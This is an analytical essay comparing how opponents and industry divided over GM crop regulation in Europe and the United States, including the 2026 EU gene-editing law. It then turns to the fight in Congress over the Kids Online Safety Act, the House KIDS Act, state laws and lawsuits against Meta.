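Opponents of nuclear power mostly shared a goal but disagreed over tactics. European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops objected for very different reasons, but in the late 1990s they united behind one demand, while the businesses on the other side split. In the United States, the food industry put up little resistance to the same crops.

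To make a GM crop, scientists alter a plant's genes directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Most of the early crops either survived a weedkiller or produced their own insecticide. A GM soybean and a GM maize reached world markets in 1996. GM crops covered 1.7 million hectares worldwide that year and 39.9 million in 1999, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018).

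European and American policies on genetically modified (GM) crops were similar in the mid-1980s, as Bernauer (2003) recounts in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*. By 2002, American farmers could choose from more than 50 GM varieties, and food makers did not have to label foods made from them. Farmers in the European Union (EU) grew almost no GM crops, and labelled GM foods had nearly disappeared from European shops.

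### One demand, many reasons

In *Social Movement Organizations' Reactions to Genetic Engineering in Agriculture*, a study of American advocacy groups, Reisner (2001) found that GM crops touched on the main concerns of several movements: human health, the environment and corporate control of food. Each group could therefore oppose the crops without changing its other positions.

European groups were just as varied. Environmentalists worried about wildlife, and consumer groups wanted shoppers to have a choice. The Confédération Paysanne, a French union of small farmers, opposed GM crops as part of a larger fight against industrial agriculture, which it saw as a threat to small farms. *Food, Farms & Solidarity* (McDonell, 2016), a review of an anthropologist's book about the union, credits it with a pivotal role in the European bans.

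European groups opposed to GM crops would have struggled to agree on conditions for accepting one. A consumer group might have settled for a clear label, but a label would not have satisfied a small farmer who objected to patented seed. The groups did not have to agree, because EU governments had to approve each crop before anyone could grow or sell it, and every objection was a reason to stop the approvals.

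British and French opponents of GM crops could act independently, so they did not need to agree on tactics. British activists mostly destroyed crops covertly, while the French did it openly, a contrast that Doherty and Hayes (2012) examine in *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities*. A similar disagreement, over whether to cut a fence, had broken up the Clamshell Alliance at Seabrook, but those activists had belonged to a single organisation that made decisions by consensus.

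Public opposition to GM food also rose between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, according to surveys that Mohorčich reproduces. Press coverage increased before opposition did. The social scientist George Gaskell found that hostile opinion was associated with the amount of coverage but not with its tone.

### The supermarkets change sides

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in 1998 that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand products. Its managers claimed in Farmers Weekly's *Iceland non-GM stance 'anti-British'* (1999) that government officials had told the company it would not find enough non-GM crops and that its policy would damage the national interest. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's followed early in 1999, and the other British chains did so soon after. Houchin (1999) reported in *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce*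 that by December own-label products with GM ingredients were hard to find.

Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that a rather small percentage of its customers had demanded the change, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. But even fewer customers wanted GM food.

A supermarket had almost nothing to gain from GM ingredients. The food would taste no different, so the chain could not expect them to attract customers, and the savings would be small. Bernauer cites an estimate that if every farmer in the world switched to GM soybeans, the price would fall by 1.7%. Suppose a chain sells £100 million of own-brand food containing soya, makes a 4% profit on it and spends £2 million on the soya. It would save £34,000 from the lower price, but if it lost 1% of those sales to a competitor, it would lose £40,000 in profit.

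Supermarket chains were especially exposed to objections to GM ingredients in their own-brand food, because customers would blame the shop rather than a manufacturer. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry*, describe how large retailers from five EU countries and Switzerland, including Sainsbury's, Carrefour and Migros, then formed a consortium to buy non-GM grain. The retailers wanted a common standard so that supplies would be interchangeable and no chain could win customers with a stricter definition of "non-GM". Most of them charged nothing extra for non-GM products. The food manufacturer Unilever gave up GM ingredients in its European products in May 2000, and Nestlé did so wherever it judged that the public demanded it.

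The biotechnology companies had concentrated on farmers, regulators and investors and paid little attention to supermarkets, as Messer notes in a review of *Fighting for the Future of Food*, the main book on the dispute. The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, who wrote the book, think the companies were also carried away by their own scientists' excitement. *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* (Schurman and Munro, 2010) calls the resulting hype a political mistake that gave activists room to manoeuvre.

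Schurman and Munro argue more broadly that if a few supermarkets refuse an ingredient, everyone further up the supply chain has to respond, even if most of the public does not care. Farmers depend on grain traders, who depend on food makers, who depend on supermarkets. *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) treats this industry structure as a primary reason for the movement's success in western Europe.

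Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, give more weight to the public. In their account, public outrage about GM food helped campaign groups mobilise, and the campaigns then broke up the alliance of producers. Bernauer defines this outrage as dislike of the technology combined with distrust of the regulators. Food processors and retailers, which the campaigns could hurt most, moved towards supporting stricter rules.

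The Dutch and Spanish cases suggest that Schurman and Munro are right about supply chains. Only 25% of Dutch people and 30% of Spaniards opposed GM food in 1999, among the lowest figures in Europe. But the largest Dutch retailers asked suppliers to label GM ingredients that year, and most suppliers changed their recipes to avoid the label. In Spain, French companies owned or partly owned three of the largest chains and applied their non-GM policy there. Public opposition in France could therefore keep GM products out of Spanish shops. Bernauer and Meins can still reply that retailers would not have acted without public opposition in some country.

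### Moratorium, labels and opt-outs

National governments had started to act on their own. In 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had just approved. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block all new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products.

The five governments had enough votes to block new approvals. The 15 member states shared 87 votes, weighted roughly by population, and a crop needed 62 to pass. The five held 30, which left the other ten with only 57. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could legally approve a crop itself if governments could not decide, but it chose not to. People call the moratorium de facto because no law imposed it. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004.

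The most cautious countries tightened their rules on GM crops, and most governments that favored the crops followed to preserve the common market, a process Bernauer calls "ratcheting up." If each country had set its own rules, food could no longer have moved freely across borders, and these governments thought that would be worse than strict rules for everyone.

The rules that the five had demanded took effect in 2004. Food makers had to label products made from GM crops even if no test could detect the modification, as with refined soya oil. Each business had to keep records of where it got GM material and where it sent it. The rules allowed accidental traces of up to 0.9% per ingredient and exempted meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed. The feed exemption mattered because most imported GM soya and maize went to animals.

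The United States, supported by Argentina and Canada, had taken the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006, after the moratorium had ended, that it had caused unjustified delays. The trade rules may have had more influence on the wording of European law than on the moratorium. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* argues that they gave legitimacy to the biotechnology side's claim that science could assess the risks, and that the movement's demands for openness and public participation also became part of EU policy.

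Approvals for import resumed, but farming barely changed. Farmers could legally grow one GM maize, and most of those who did were in Spain. The EU also approved a potato in 2010, but its maker withdrew it and a court annulled the approval in 2013. In 2015 the EU let countries ban GM crops on their own territory for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. The Commission hoped that governments that could ban the crops at home would stop blocking approvals for other countries. Seventeen of the 28 member states soon opted out entirely, but the deadlock over approvals continued.

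### Labelling fights in the American states

*Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces the movement against genetic engineering in farming to the United States in the 1970s. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) reports that the movement had a "negligible impact" there in the late 1990s. Biotechnology firms, farmers, food makers and shops all defended the crops. When exports to Europe fell, higher farm subsidies helped keep growers from turning against the seed companies.

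American food companies abandoned GM crops when they feared losing customers. Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, dropped its GM potato after restaurant chains and processors worried about campaigns against their French fries. It dropped its GM wheat in 2004 because growers feared that foreign buyers would refuse it. GM soybeans and maize survived because most of the American crop became animal feed, oil or syrup, where shoppers did not notice it.

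In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have alerted shoppers to GM ingredients by requiring labels on many foods that contained them. A September poll had found 61% in favour and 25% against. Opponents of the measure then spent most of their $46 million on advertisements, some of which warned that it would add hundreds of dollars a year to a family's grocery bill. Supporters raised about $9 million. The proposition lost by 51.4% to 48.6%. The opponents' greater spending surely helped, though support for ballot measures often drops as voters hear the case against them.

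The food industry's united front in California was awkward for companies that also sold organic food. General Mills, which owned the organic brand Cascadian Farm, and Coca-Cola, which owned Honest Tea, both paid to defeat a measure that many of those brands' customers supported, and campaigners called for boycotts.

When Washington State held a similar vote in 2013, the Grocery Manufacturers Association, the main food lobby, put members' contributions in a special account and spent $11 million of the money under its own name. This let members such as PepsiCo and Nestlé oppose labels without their customers finding out. The state's attorney general sued, and in 2016 a judge fined the association $18 million for concealing the donors. Firms risk less by backing their industry's position in secret, and the lawsuit took away that secrecy.

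The Washington measure lost narrowly. A measure in Oregon lost in 2014 by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million, and one in Colorado lost by almost two to one. Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws, but neither would take effect until enough neighbouring states had done the same, because legislators did not want their state to face industry lawsuits alone.

In May 2014, Vermont's governor signed a labeling law that would take effect whether or not other states passed similar laws. From 1 July 2016, it required labels on genetically modified food to include the words "produced with genetic engineering", with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. The Grocery Manufacturers Association sued, but in April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend the law.

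Vermont has only about 625,000 people, but its labelling law affected national companies more widely because they do not have a separate warehouse for each state. They could print special packages for Vermont, stop selling there or label everything. Few liked these options, so the companies asked Congress to override the state. In July 2015 the House of Representatives voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have preempted state laws and left labelling voluntary.

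### Campbell Soup and the law of 2016

In January 2016, Campbell Soup announced that it supported mandatory national labelling and would leave every coalition that opposed such labels. The company had helped pay for the campaign against Proposition 37. It still considered GM ingredients safe, and about three-quarters of its products contained them. Its chief executive, Denise Morrison, complained that Vermont would require a label on Campbell's plain SpaghettiOs but not on the version with meatballs, because the state had exempted products containing meat.

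Campbell still agreed with the rest of the industry that a federal law should replace Vermont's. But the other companies had insisted that any label be voluntary, and Campbell, a large member of the industry, had now said publicly that it would accept a mandatory one. In March, supporters of a bill for voluntary labeling won only 48 of the 60 votes they needed in the Senate to end debate. Within days, General Mills said it would label its products nationwide, and Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra made similar announcements.

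Pat Roberts and Debbie Stabenow, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate agriculture committee, announced a compromise on 23 June. Disclosure would be mandatory, but companies could choose between words, a symbol and a code that shoppers scan with a phone. States could no longer require their own labels. The Grocery Manufacturers Association supported the deal, so most of the industry was united again. The Senate passed it by 63 votes to 30, the House by 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

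Opponents of GM food split over the compromise law. The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, supported it, pointing out that it would apply in all 50 states and cover thousands of products that Vermont had exempted. The law also let certified organic producers describe their food as non-GMO without further proof.

The Organic Consumers Association, the Center for Food Safety and other campaign groups wanted to keep Vermont's law. They said that a code would hide the information from people who needed it but had no smartphone or no time to scan every can. The bill also contained no federal fines. The FDA warned that the bill's definition of GM food might leave out products such as soya oil, which contain no genetic material. The Organic Consumers Association accused its former allies of treachery, and the soap company Dr. Bronner's left the Organic Trade Association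 in protest.

Organic companies and campaigners had different things to lose. Organic rules already forbid GM ingredients, so an organic company does not need a label on its competitors' food to sell its own. A weak label might help it, since shoppers who cannot tell which ordinary products are GM can buy organic to avoid them. Campaigners wanted the label because it might drive GM ingredients out of ordinary food, as it had in Europe. The compromise gave organic companies a marketing advantage but ended the campaigners' only working law.

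A united movement could not have stopped the law in the House, but it would have had some chance in the Senate. On 6 July senators voted 65 to 32 to end debate, so blocking the bill would have required six of them to switch. The Organic Trade Association had influence with Stabenow, who had insisted on the protections for organic food. Without its support, she would have found it harder to present the deal as a gain for consumers.

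Delay also favored the campaigners this time. Congress was about to leave for the summer, and every week more companies printed the label wording Vermont required on packages sold across the country. A few months later, it would have been hard to argue that labels were impossibly expensive.

Still, many of the Democrats who voted for the deal came from farming states, and farm groups and food companies were pressing them harder than organic businesses could. The same companies would have tried again in the autumn. United opponents might well have delayed the deal, and perhaps won a printed label in place of the code, but they probably could not have saved Vermont's law for long.

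Later events have mostly supported the critics' complaints. A 2017 study ordered by Congress found that most shoppers had technical trouble with the codes. The Department of Agriculture's rules, mandatory since January 2022, use the word "bioengineered." They also exempted refined ingredients in which tests could not detect modified genes, but in October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the department was wrong to exempt them.

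The dispute within the industry also had lasting effects. Campbell left the Grocery Manufacturers Association in 2017, and Nestlé, Mars, Unilever and others followed, partly over other disputes about labels and nutrition. The association changed its name in 2020. So many large members left that the association was in trouble, whereas oil companies that broke with their industry over methane had to worry about becoming isolated.

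Companies may have been wrong to fear the label. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk surveyed people before and after Vermont's labels appeared and found that opposition to GM food fell by 19% there, relative to the rest of the country. By contrast, Mohorčich reports that people in countries with mandatory labels are more critical of the technology, but critical publics are also more likely to demand labels. The Vermont comparison is the better evidence, although it covers one small state and a few months.

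### Europe's new law on gene editing

Newer methods let breeders make small changes to a plant's own genes, or add genes from plants it could cross with naturally. The best known is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. The EU calls these methods new genomic techniques (NGTs). In 2018 its highest court ruled that the existing GM law applied to them, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed to relax the rules for them.

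On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to a law on plants made with new genetic modification techniques. The law divides these plants into two categories (EUbusiness, *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants*, 2026).

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | Those with larger or more complex changes |
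| Weedkiller tolerance or built-in insecticide | Not allowed in this category | Allowed |
| Safety assessment before sale | No, once officials have verified the category | Yes |
| Labels | On seed only | On seed and food, with full tracing |
| National bans on growing | No | Yes |
| Use in organic farming | No | No |

Friends of the Earth Europe, an environmental network, called the vote "a dark day for European citizens" in a statement that EUbusiness published as *New GMOs* (2026). It objected that shoppers would no longer know what they were eating and that large companies could use patents to control traits that also occur in nature. Its claim that the law exempts the new plants from all safety checks and labels is overstated, because both still apply to NGT-2 plants. The dispute over patents is harder to judge. The law bars patents on traits that occur in nature, and members of Parliament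 say they added safeguards for farmers, but critics think companies will get around them.

Ingredients Network's *EU pushes ahead on 'more innovative plant breeding'* (2026) reported before the vote that consumer groups had also raised concerns. Farmers were divided. Copa-Cogeca, the largest European farm lobby, wanted the new plants because they might resist drought and disease. Via Campesina's European branch, to which the Confédération Paysanne belongs, opposed them, mainly over patents and the loss of tracing. Organic farmers' organisations feared that seed or pollen from neighbouring farms would bring the new plants into organic fields.

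The law gave organic farmers part of what they wanted. It kept the new plants out of organic production, required labels on seed and stated that the unavoidable presence of some NGT-1 material would not break the organic rules. This did not win over the organic movement, but it addressed one of its most practical objections. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026), Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, who favour the techniques, list the organic ban among the law's remaining limitations.

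On the other side, 30 organisations from across the European food chain jointly welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Such a coalition had not been possible in 1999.

The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GM rules cover the new plants. The European Commission still has to adopt detailed rules, including on how officials will verify that a plant belongs in NGT-1.

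### Why Europe and America diverged

Food scares do not explain the European reaction well, though many people blame them for it. In March 1996, after years of saying that beef was safe, the British government admitted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, had probably killed people. The first GM soybeans arrived a few months later. If the scare had turned people directly against GM food, Britain should have been among the most hostile countries in the survey taken that autumn, but only 33% of Britons were opposed, a smaller share than in nine of the other 15 countries. The scare also cannot explain why 69% of Austrians were opposed.

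Mad cow disease more plausibly mattered because it gave people a reason to distrust officials who called a new food safe, and activists used that distrust when the crops arrived. Opposition in Britain rose to more than half the public by 1999. Americans had their own food scare in 2000, when a GM maize approved only for animals turned up in taco shells, but they trusted their regulators more. Bernauer thinks the episode caused only small divisions in the American industry's alliance.

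Bernauer rejects the charge of protectionism made by American officials and companies, who said Europe was using safety rules to keep out American crops. The European companies that did most to shut out GM grain were food makers and supermarkets, which buy grain and gain nothing from making it scarcer. He also estimates that most of the economic cost of the restrictions may have fallen on Europe. European seed and chemical companies had GM crops of their own to sell. Trade interests explain more about policy in the United States, where a few exporters with a lot to lose pushed the government to take Europe to the WTO.

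Political institutions gave opponents more opportunities in Europe than in the United States. One hostile government could ban a crop, and five could stop approvals for all 15 member states. In the United States, federal agencies made the decisions, and states had little room to differ. Bernauer predicted in 2003 that if American rules tightened, the change would start with a state labelling law that forced companies elsewhere to adapt. The law came from Vermont rather than a large state as he expected, but companies began to relabel their products nationwide, much as he had described. Congress could then end the process with a single vote. No EU institution could have overruled a hostile government such as Austria's in that way.

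Europe and the United States differed in public trust, institutions and how concentrated their supermarkets were, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered most. The new EU law is slightly more informative because it changed policy within much the same institutions. Governments could still have blocked it, but most no longer wanted to, and the food industry, which had abandoned the biotechnology companies in 1999, largely supported them again. But the products had changed too. Many of the new plants contain no foreign genes, and the law's less strict category excludes the two traits that people had argued about most.

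Supermarkets have not yet had to decide whether to stock food made from NGT crops, and Friends of the Earth Europe expects none of these crops to be ready for the European market in the next few years. In 1998 labels gave retailers a reason to change their recipes, but food made from NGT-1 plants will carry no label, so shoppers who want to avoid it will have to buy organic or trust the shop.

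## Social media and children's safety in the US Congress

European opponents of GM crops could unite because they only had to stop governments from approving the crops. Critics of social media in the United States have a harder task, because American teenagers already use the platforms and changing how these work requires a new law, a court order or the companies' consent. The main bill is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced in February 2022.

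KOSA centers on a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms. Shopkeepers have long had a similar duty, and may owe damages if a customer slips in a puddle they ignored, but probably not if they mopped regularly and put up a sign. Under the 2026 text, platforms would have to take reasonable measures against harms to users under 17 that include suicide, eating disorders, sexual exploitation, bullying, substance abuse and addictive design, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). They would also have to give minors the most protective privacy and safety settings by default.

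With a duty of this kind, Congress does not have to list every harmful feature, and companies could soon design around such a list. But companies and everyone who posts on their platforms then have to guess what a regulator or a court will consider reasonable.

### Parents, civil-liberties groups and LGBTQ groups

Parents whose children died have been the bill's most visible supporters. Maurine Molak's son David killed himself at 16 after being cyberbullied. She co-founded ParentsSOS and has flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to meet lawmakers, according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. Child-safety organisations such as Fairplay work alongside the parents. Daily Citizen's *Child Safety Advocates Push Congress to Pass the Kids Online Safety Act* quotes an October 2025 letter in which more than 400 organisations endorsed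 the bill.

Civil-liberties groups also criticise the platforms, especially over privacy, but many of them oppose KOSA because they expect it to produce censorship. Suppose a platform expects to lose $10,000 in legal costs whenever it leaves up a video that harms a child, and earns $1 from each harmless video. It would make more money by removing any video with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Many of the removed videos would be harmless, including some with advice on recovering from an eating disorder.

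The bill's defenders answer that the duty concerns design, such as endless scrolling and automatic recommendations, rather than what people post. A company that took reasonable care would not be liable for one video it missed. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025, they added a clause to stop the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' protected speech (EDUCAUSE Review, *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*).

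The critics are right that design and content are hard to separate for some of the listed harms. An endless feed of cooking videos is unlikely to cause an eating disorder, so a platform that has to prevent eating disorders will look at what its videos show. Their argument is weaker for compulsive use, because a phone that buzzes at 2 a.m. keeps a child awake whatever the message contains.

Civil-liberties groups also object to age checks. A platform cannot treat minors differently without some idea of which users are minors, and how much it must find out depends on the law's knowledge standard. Under an "actual knowledge" standard, a company can often accept a 12-year-old's claim to be 18. Under "constructive knowledge", it is also responsible for what it should have known. Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, wanted the tougher constructive-knowledge standard because he thinks the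 old actual-knowledge one let platforms collect young children's data illegally. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects such rules to make platforms ask users, including adults, for driving licences or face scans.

LGBTQ groups feared that hostile officials would use the bill against them by claiming that posts about gay or transgender people make children anxious or depressed. When a Senate committee approved an early version in July 2023, several lawmakers said it needed more work for this reason, as Axios (2023) reported. In February 2024 the sponsors focused the duty more narrowly on design features and left its enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rather than state attorneys general. Several large groups, including GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, then dropped their opposition.

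That compromise depended on who ran the FTC, and the presidency changed hands eleven months later. In August 2026, Sen. Edward Markey's office (2026) repeated his concern that officials could use the law against LGBTQ young people, and said this concern was more serious now that the FTC was "targeting trans kids". He still offered to keep working with the sponsors.

### Why the House did not act in 2024

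By July 2024 KOSA had enough support to pass the Senate easily. But Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, stopped it from passing without a recorded vote, according to Communications Daily's *Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids’ Bill* (2024). Paul warned on the Senate floor of a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences", according to the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024). The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had to set aside floor time for the bill. On 30 July the Senate passed KOSA, together with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3.

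A House committee approved its own version in September, but Republican leaders never called a vote of the full House. Speaker Mike Johnson liked the idea but called the Senate text "very problematic", according to a news report reproduced by Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office in *Senators Ramp up Pressure on House to Pass Online Safety, Privacy Package* (2024). In December the sponsors negotiated a new text that Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed as a defender of free speech. This did not persuade the leadership, and an aide told Axios (2024) that House Republicans were concerned about the bill's likely effect on free speech.

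Meta and Google were also fighting the bill, so the House leaders' public explanation may be incomplete. Parents and child-safety groups nearly all supported the same text, so disunity among them did not kill it. Civil-liberties groups probably made it easier for the leaders to block the bill, since citing those groups' objections did not look like doing large companies a favour. But the leaders control which bills reach the floor and could have blocked this one without those objections.

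### The House bill of 2026

In late 2025, House Republicans wrote their own version of KOSA, which left out the duty of care and overrode state laws on the same subjects. Feiner reported in *A leading kids safety bill has been poison pilled, supporters say* that supporters of the Senate bill considered the House version worse than doing nothing. They had something to lose, because states were already passing their own laws and families were suing. In a letter quoted by Shapero and Nazzaro, more than 500 parents wrote that they would never have supported KOSA "had we known what the House would do".

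On 5 March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the text on a party-line vote, as part of a package of 12 bills called the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, then negotiated a compromise with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, which they announced on 22 June. It added privacy protections for minors and a register of data brokers (companies that trade in personal information). It also changed the preemption clause so that federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

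The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, under a procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill cleared that threshold by 11 votes and could not have done so without Democratic votes. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) compares the bill with the Senate's.

| | Senate bill (KOSA) | House bill (KIDS Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What platforms must do | Take reasonable care to prevent and reduce harm | Have and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address harm |
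| Harms covered | A long list, including eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use | A shorter list: violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception |
| Stricter state laws | Allowed | Allowed since the June compromise |
| Furthest stage by August 2026 | Approved by a Senate committee | Passed by the House |

In practice, the two bills would require different proof. A company that enforces sensible written policies could probably defend itself under the House bill even if its recommendations were making teenagers ill. Under the Senate bill, a regulator could argue that the recommendations themselves were the failure.

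Child-safety groups divided over the compromise, the KIDS Act. Fifteen children's and medical organisations wrote in support of it, while many parent and safety groups opposed it. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who spoke at a briefing by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, said the bill would shield companies from lawsuits. Free-speech groups attacked it as too strong. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes a statement by Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression that the bill would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet as we know it".

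The dispute over lawsuits continued after the preemption clause changed. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the House language would have prevented the recent cases against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Pallone replied that the language was explicitly meant to let states pass and enforce stronger laws, including a duty of care. They may have been talking about different things, since a clause can protect new state statutes and still leave doubt about lawsuits under older, general rules such as negligence. A company sued under those rules could argue that it had met the federal standard. By August, however, Golin considered the disagreement over preemption resolved.

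Refusing the early House version seems to have worked. Between December and June the House narrowed preemption and accepted a constructive-knowledge standard, and bereaved parents played a large part in those negotiations. If they had accepted the first offer, they would have had little left to bargain with. It also helped that Guthrie needed Democratic votes, and that juries in California and New Mexico had found against social media companies in March, which made any bill that threatened such lawsuits harder to defend.

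The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote on 5 August, with the duty of care intact and 75 co-sponsors. Blackburn called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it. John Thune, the Republican majority leader and a supporter of KOSA, then had to decide whether to give it scarce floor time. Experts who spoke to The Record expected the bill to struggle before the November elections but thought it had some chance afterwards. Any bill that has not passed both chambers in identical form will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

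Blackburn had also been negotiating with the White House over a deal to preempt some state AI laws in exchange for support for KOSA. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child-safety groups were uneasy about the trade and that White House factions disagreed about how broad the preemption should be.

### Tactics and values

Some supporters of the House bill would have preferred a stronger one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, told Politico that it was "a good first step" but not how he would have written it, and that his party was not in the majority. He and Blumenthal disagree mainly about whether Congress will pass the Senate version and whether a weak law makes a stronger one less likely.

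The same guarantee would further alarm the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. It objects that the government should not redesign places where people speak, and a better forecast of House votes would not change that. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, holds a similar view. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) quotes a fellow there calling the Senate bill "a dangerous assault on free speech". Better leadership or more trust between groups might have prevented part of the tobacco quarrel of 1997, but they can do little about this disagreement.

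The values conflict mostly concerns speech, so it is narrower than it looks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and more than a dozen other groups supported a separate bill to limit advertising to minors through AI chatbots and the use of children's conversations with the chatbots. The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, and seven partner organisations complained that the committee's package did too little about discrimination and personal data for people of all ages. Privacy rules that covered everybody would not require companies to work out who was a child, but they would do little about bullying or eating disorders, so they could not replace what the parents want.

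People who agree about speech can still choose different bills because they expect different results in court. Suppose the Senate bill would do 10 units of good and the House bill 4, and courts would uphold the House bill 80% of the time. The House bill's expected benefit is then 3.2 units, so the Senate bill is the better choice only if its chance of being upheld is above 32%. Gus Bilirakis, a Republican member of the House committee, said that a law that a court strikes down "does not protect a child". Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who opposes the duty of care, thinks the House wrote "reasonable policies" partly in response to court decisions.

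The concessions that win allies can make a law harder to defend in court. The Senate bill exempts news and sports sites that publish their own material, and the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, welcomed the committee's vote. But courts have blocked or struck down state laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia partly because of similar exemptions, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026). Judges tend to see a law that exempts some sites because of what they publish as a rule about content, which is much harder to justify under the First Amendment. The Arkansas court objected that the state had favoured film studios and established media over "the TikTok chef".

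### The companies divide as well

The technology industry split over KOSA. In January 2024 Snap, which owns Snapchat, endorsed the bill, breaking with NetChoice, a trade association to which it belonged. Microsoft and X followed within days, and Apple endorsed the reintroduced bill in May 2025. Three of the four had fairly little to lose by supporting it. Apple runs no large social network, few teenagers use Microsoft's LinkedIn, and X had told senators that less than 1% of its American users were aged 13 to 17. Snap had more at stake because teenagers are central to its business.

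Meta and Google kept opposing the bill through their trade associations. Before the August vote, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include both companies and Amazon, told the committee that parents should decide how their children use the internet. NetChoice preferred the House bill but still said that it, too, was unconstitutional. An industry source told Roll Call that companies have more experience with "reasonable" policies than with a duty of care.

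Meta wants app stores to check users' ages, while Apple and Google, which run the two largest stores, would rather leave more of the responsibility with the apps that create the risk. The proposed App Store Accountability Act would make a store verify each customer's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A family whose child uses 30 apps would go through one age check instead of as many as 30. But the store would have to check everyone, including adults who only want a weather app, and it could not control what a child opens in a web browser.

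As Olson would have expected, Meta and Google can oppose a duty of care together but become rivals over who should check users' ages. Each has a reasonable argument for leaving that work to somebody else.

*Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (The Daily Signal, June 2026) reported that Meta had dropped its opposition to Blackburn's package with the White House because it included both preemption and the app-store bill. One KOSA advocate said that if Meta accepted a version of the bill, it was probably "a KOSA that I wouldn't want". That suspicion is understandable but a poor general rule, since Meta could also have decided that sharing the burden with Apple and Google was worth accepting a stricter law.

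### Courts, states and Australia

While Congress argued, critics of the platforms used routes that did not require them to agree on a single bill. State legislatures passed many laws, but few have survived in court. Besides the five states with exemptions that judges objected to, a court blocked a Utah law against addictive design. Its sponsor, Jordan Teuscher, described how hard it was even to decide whether a gaming platform such as Roblox counts as social media. A Texas law requiring app stores to check ages remained in effect in July 2026 while a district court considered it.

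Lawsuits have achieved more than Congress has. A plaintiff can rely on existing law and has to persuade only a judge and perhaps a jury, rather than a majority in both chambers. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. Meta said it would appeal.

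That same month Meta reached a settlement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, eight days into a trial in Oakland, California. Under the terms described in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Meta would pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years while denying wrongdoing. Users under 18 would by default be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift those limits. Meta would also verify ages, hide like counts from minors and pay for an outside auditor. The settlement still needed the court's approval at the end of August.

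These terms are in some ways tougher than KOSA, which sets no time limits, but they apply to only one company. They may also be safer from a First Amendment challenge, because Meta agreed to them, as the cigarette makers agreed to advertising limits in 1998. The attorneys general, who came from both parties, had to agree with each other, but they were negotiating over one defendant's conduct with a trial under way.

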